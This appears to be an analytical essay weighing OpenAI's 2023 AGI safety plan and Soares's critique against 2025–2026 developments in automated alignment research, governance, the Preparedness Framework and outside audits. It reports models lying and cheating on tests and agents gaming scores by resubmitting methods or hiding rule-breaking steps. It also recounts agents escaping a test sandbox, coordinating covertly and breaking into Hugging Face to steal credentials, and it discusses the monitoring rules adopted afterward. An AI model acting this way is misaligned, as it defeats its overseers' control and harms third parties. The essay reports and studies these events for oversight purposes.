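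This counts against OpenAI on the ratio, because giving safety researchers the chips it had promised them was one of the simplest ways to improve that ratio. It doesn't show that the research would have failed.

### OpenAI's automated intern

OpenAI's next public targets were for AI research in general. In October 2025, Altman called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026).

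OpenAI met the first target. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every human workday. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the 2028 target.

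An automated AI researcher can work on alignment, as OpenAI points out, but it can also make the next model more capable. Critics of the 2022 statement had worried about this. One imagined a well-meaning researcher whose assistant doubles the speed of alignment work, and who thinks a slightly bigger model might speed it up tenfold. Leike had accepted in March 2022 that AI might already be automating capabilities research by the time it contributed much to alignment, but he expected that automation whether or not his team built an alignment assistant.

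OpenAI sorts its agents' work by stage, such as writing code or analysing experiments, not by whether it served safety or capability, so the figures cannot show whether the ratio of safety to capability has risen since 2023. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, became more optimistic after leaving OpenAI. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025, when newly trained reasoning models lied and cheated on programming tests. Anthropic measures such behaviour by having one AI try to provoke a model into misbehaving and another grade the result. By this measure, its models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and fairly simple additions to their training reduced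 one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost zero. This is good evidence that alignment can be improved step by step, at least while people can understand what the models do.

Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". Once people can no longer follow a model's actions, he writes, developers will be optimising against a test that they can't inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear way to score an answer, and made little progress. In Transformer's article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that methods for using AI to supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected. But he also said that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people.

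The largest test of automated alignment research so far did not include fuzzy tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

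Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these results using a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method improved on the original model in a further test that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

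For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 scored attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

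These results mostly address Soares's complaint about the ratio. If much of the backlog consists of problems like these, AI can now work through it cheaply, and a pause might not need to last as long as he supposed. The results also show that AI can help with alignment without being perfectly aligned, if people can reliably score its work. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. A program that read their code could catch this, but Soares's objection concerns assistants whose tricks nobody can catch, and the experiment did not include any.

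The work that Soares thought OpenAI's method left out is harder to score, and AI has done worse at judging research of that kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

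That is a problem for a plan in which AI helps people review alignment research. Experts also fell well short of full agreement, even on pairs chosen for confident answers, which casts some doubt on Leike's claim about evaluation. But the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work, and a model can have poor research judgement without being misaligned.

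AI has a similar weakness in proposing research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals in four fields with papers that people published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals from literature available in 2025. The proposals covered many of the same topics as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, marked the AI proposals down most on their chances of success.

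Leike thinks automation can compensate for poor judgement because models could try many ideas, including bad ones, and repeat the most interesting experiments until people trust the results. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* replied that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If so, repeating an experiment with more copies would catch random errors but not mistakes in judgement that all the copies share.

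## Slowing down, sharing control and what OpenAI has done since 2023

Altman wrote in his plan that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments, to solve alignment or to give society time to adapt. Soares commented that this "sounds nice in principle", but that the only plan he had heard for it was gradual deployment. A company can release its models gradually without its rivals agreeing to anything, so gradual deployment was hardly a plan for coordination. Altman left the sentence unchanged.

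### Who should have access to early AGI

Altman's second principle was that the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance should be widely and fairly shared. Soares fully supported sharing the benefits but objected to sharing access and governance in the short term. He guessed that early AGIs would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the world, so equal access sounded to him like "a nuclear bomb in every household". He thought equal access would become critical once the world was out of acute danger.

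He also thought "design-by-committee" was a bad way to avert the destruction of the world. In the long run, he expected people to do things like run thousands of copies of their own brains at 1,000 times normal speed, and he thought it would be dystopian to subject them to the will of American taxpayers. He did want the will of all humans to help decide where superintelligence guides the future. But he expected a pretty bad result if everyone voted for a favourite style of government and an AGI imposed the winner. Soares had doubts about Altman's call for public consultation on major decisions, and said they might ease if he saw a more detailed proposal, which Altman had not included.

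Soares approved of developers who make their AGI research private because they don't think the world would use it wisely. He opposed secret attempts to control the world, but would support secret work on defensive technology, for example to buy time. He thought governments would ideally do this work. If someone was building superweapons and governments weren't responding, he thought private groups could build something to stop them, provided the groups did not put people at great risk themselves. He added that people who believe they meet this condition are often wrong.

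In the plan, Altman argued that wide access would decentralise power, produce more and better research, and bring in ideas from more people. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, put the political argument more strongly. He wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way, which he considers much better. He also argued that no company can protect society alone because, for instance, many people will need capable AI to secure their software before attackers use similar AI against it.

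The nuclear comparison fits models that people can download better than models that a company runs on its own computers. A company running an AGI itself can refuse requests, watch for misuse and switch the system off, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded the model. Altman's 2023 plan included both kinds of access. Soares's position also has a problem, because if early AGI does confer a decisive strategic advantage, restricting access leaves that advantage with whoever built it. He opposed rule by a small group but did not explain who should hold the system until the danger had passed.

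OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with extra safeguards and argues that defenders have limited time to use such models before the same abilities spread. Altman now accepts that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' power for society's safety, which is closer to Soares's distinction between the short and the long term.

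### The profit cap, the nonprofit and the Charter clause

Soares commented on three of the promises Altman made about OpenAI's conduct. He called the Charter clause "really cool" and the cap on shareholders' returns "also rad", but he found the promise to change deployment plans too vague. He did not discuss nonprofit control, independent audits or government insight into large training runs. What happened to those promises is therefore evidence about OpenAI's reliability, but it doesn't confirm or refute his comments.

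In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that calls the change a major loss for the public, reports that the restructuring removed OpenAI's profit cap and gave the nonprofit a stake now worth close to $200 billion.

Altman had said the cap on investors' returns was there so that OpenAI would not be tempted to pursue unlimited profit and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. With a cap, investors gain nothing from a riskier plan if a cautious one would already earn them the maximum, whereas without a cap the riskier plan can earn them more. The nonprofit's large stake pays for charitable work, but it also means that the nonprofit, which oversees the company, gains when the company makes more money.

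The nonprofit kept some important powers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the restructuring. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. When the directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release. These powers are narrower than those Altman described in 2023, when the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and cancel what OpenAI owed its shareholders.

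The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back.

However, the Not For Private Gain campaign doubts that the committee is independent enough or has enough staff. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and OpenAI had not named one after ten months. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the campaign found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff works on overseeing the company.

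In its Charter, OpenAI promises to drop out of the race and help another project if that project is about to reach AGI first, shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. The clause formally remains in force because the restructuring agreements require the corporation to adopt the Charter. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked who decides whether the odds are that good, what counts as AGI, and which projects are safety-conscious enough. He wanted OpenAI to settle these questions in advance so that it could not change the criteria later, and set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

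In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm the commitment and explain how it would carry it out. Altman's *Our principles* does not mention the clause, although he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with other AGI developers to address serious problems before proceeding. These questions have become more pressing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI believes AI systems working alongside its researchers may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. If a rival is progressing as quickly, its odds of reaching AGI within two years could already be close to the Charter's example. OpenAI would then have to judge whether that rival was both ahead and careful, and would have a large financial interest in concluding that it was not.

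### When OpenAI's rules require it to stop

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's most specific answer to Soares's complaint about vagueness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, such as biology or cybersecurity. If the capability is "Critical", safeguards are also required during development. OpenAI still judges its own compliance. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

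The 2025 update also allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

There is a reasonable argument for this provision, which lets OpenAI relax its standards when a careless rival pulls ahead. If criminals can already use the rival's dangerous model, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding a similar one. But if every developer follows the same rule, one careless release can lower everyone's standards. Under the Charter clause, by contrast, OpenAI would stop racing when a careful rival pulls ahead.

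In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the newer framework, so its strongest promise about stopping is missing from the document the state can most directly enforce. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

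### The 2026 training pause

OpenAI's rules faced their hardest test that summer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which copied private code and stole credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

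There had been earlier warnings. The agents had been using an improvised message board since May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. The company had systems for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not run them on these evaluations.

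On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as the framework required.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a broader slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tried smaller runs and looked for more evidence of alignment. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security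 boundary and staff can't conclusively rule it out within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them without waiting for its rivals, but they were fairly short. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and had launched it by the 11th.

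OpenAI had written that it would update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, so the document did not yet specify the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI was still working them out when Astra arrived. In August, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes in a correction that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. OpenAI said that research leaders for each area of risk now report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

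The break-in also exposed a gap in Altman's original promise, which was about deployment. These models caused harm during testing, before OpenAI had released them, and a careful release schedule doesn't prevent a company from losing control of a system in its own laboratory. OpenAI partly addresses this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September. The company now thinks developers should have to document a system's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

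On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences, including offline environments that OpenAI had tested by having its strongest models try to break out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them while its staff use them, and guards against misuse after release. The first two stages come before Altman's promise about deployment would apply.

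### Plans for slowing down together

OpenAI has also begun to propose a way for developers to slow down together, which Soares found missing in 2023. In September 2026, Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's position that month. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and for mandatory national safety rules. He wrote that developers should put safety first if they cannot meet a safety standard without slowing down. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse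 some of them.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

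This is much closer to a plan for coordination than gradual deployment was, and Soares's 2023 comment no longer describes OpenAI's position. But a shared limit needs a way to measure capability, a threshold that everyone accepts and a way to catch anyone who exceeds it. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised that concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier" would come soon. OpenAI also stands to gain from this approach, because rules that bind everyone would keep it from falling behind less careful rivals, and it can keep building until those rules exist.

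### Auditors and outside assessors

An agreement to slow down would also need outsiders who can check whether companies are keeping it. Altman wrote in 2023 that companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later that year. OpenAI has since used outside testers, and on 12 September 2026 Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's largest step came that November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

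Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Staff from Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

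The terms limit what the public will learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem.

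Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In 2023 he proposed an audit before each new system's release, but each pilot examines selected questions over a fixed period.

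Government pressure may bring OpenAI closer to regular audits. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says the pilots fulfil commitments it made under the White House Accord. Two of the California bills that Lehane endorsed would also help create a profession of AI auditors. AB 1405 would require auditors to register and meet rules on independence and transparency, and SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Both had passed the legislature when Lehane wrote in September. He said OpenAI would prefer a federal law requiring independent assessments, so that the same standards apply everywhere.

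### Whether OpenAI's culture has changed

Soares doubted that OpenAI's culture had absorbed Altman's words about caution, and thought the company needed to become careful "even faster and more thoroughly". Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review reported significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff. The head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. Also in September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as it had before.

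Departures alone are weak evidence about a company's culture, because people leave for many reasons. Jan Leike did explain his departure in 2024, complaining about OpenAI's priorities. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and colleagues who think the culture has improved have less reason to say so publicly.

Evidence supports Lehane's claim. The company paused valuable training and paid for more monitoring, and Kolter testified that it had accepted the committee's delays. A company whose managers ignored safety would probably have done none of this. But the decisions before the break-in support Soares. Staff saw warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue, and most of the new controls came after another company had been attacked.

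The two sets of evidence are compatible if OpenAI has become better at responding to failures but is still poor at acting on early warnings. The new monitoring rule addresses that weakness. In June, staff could link suspicious activity to an evaluation and let it run. Now, when the monitor flags a likely breach, they have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm or pause the work.
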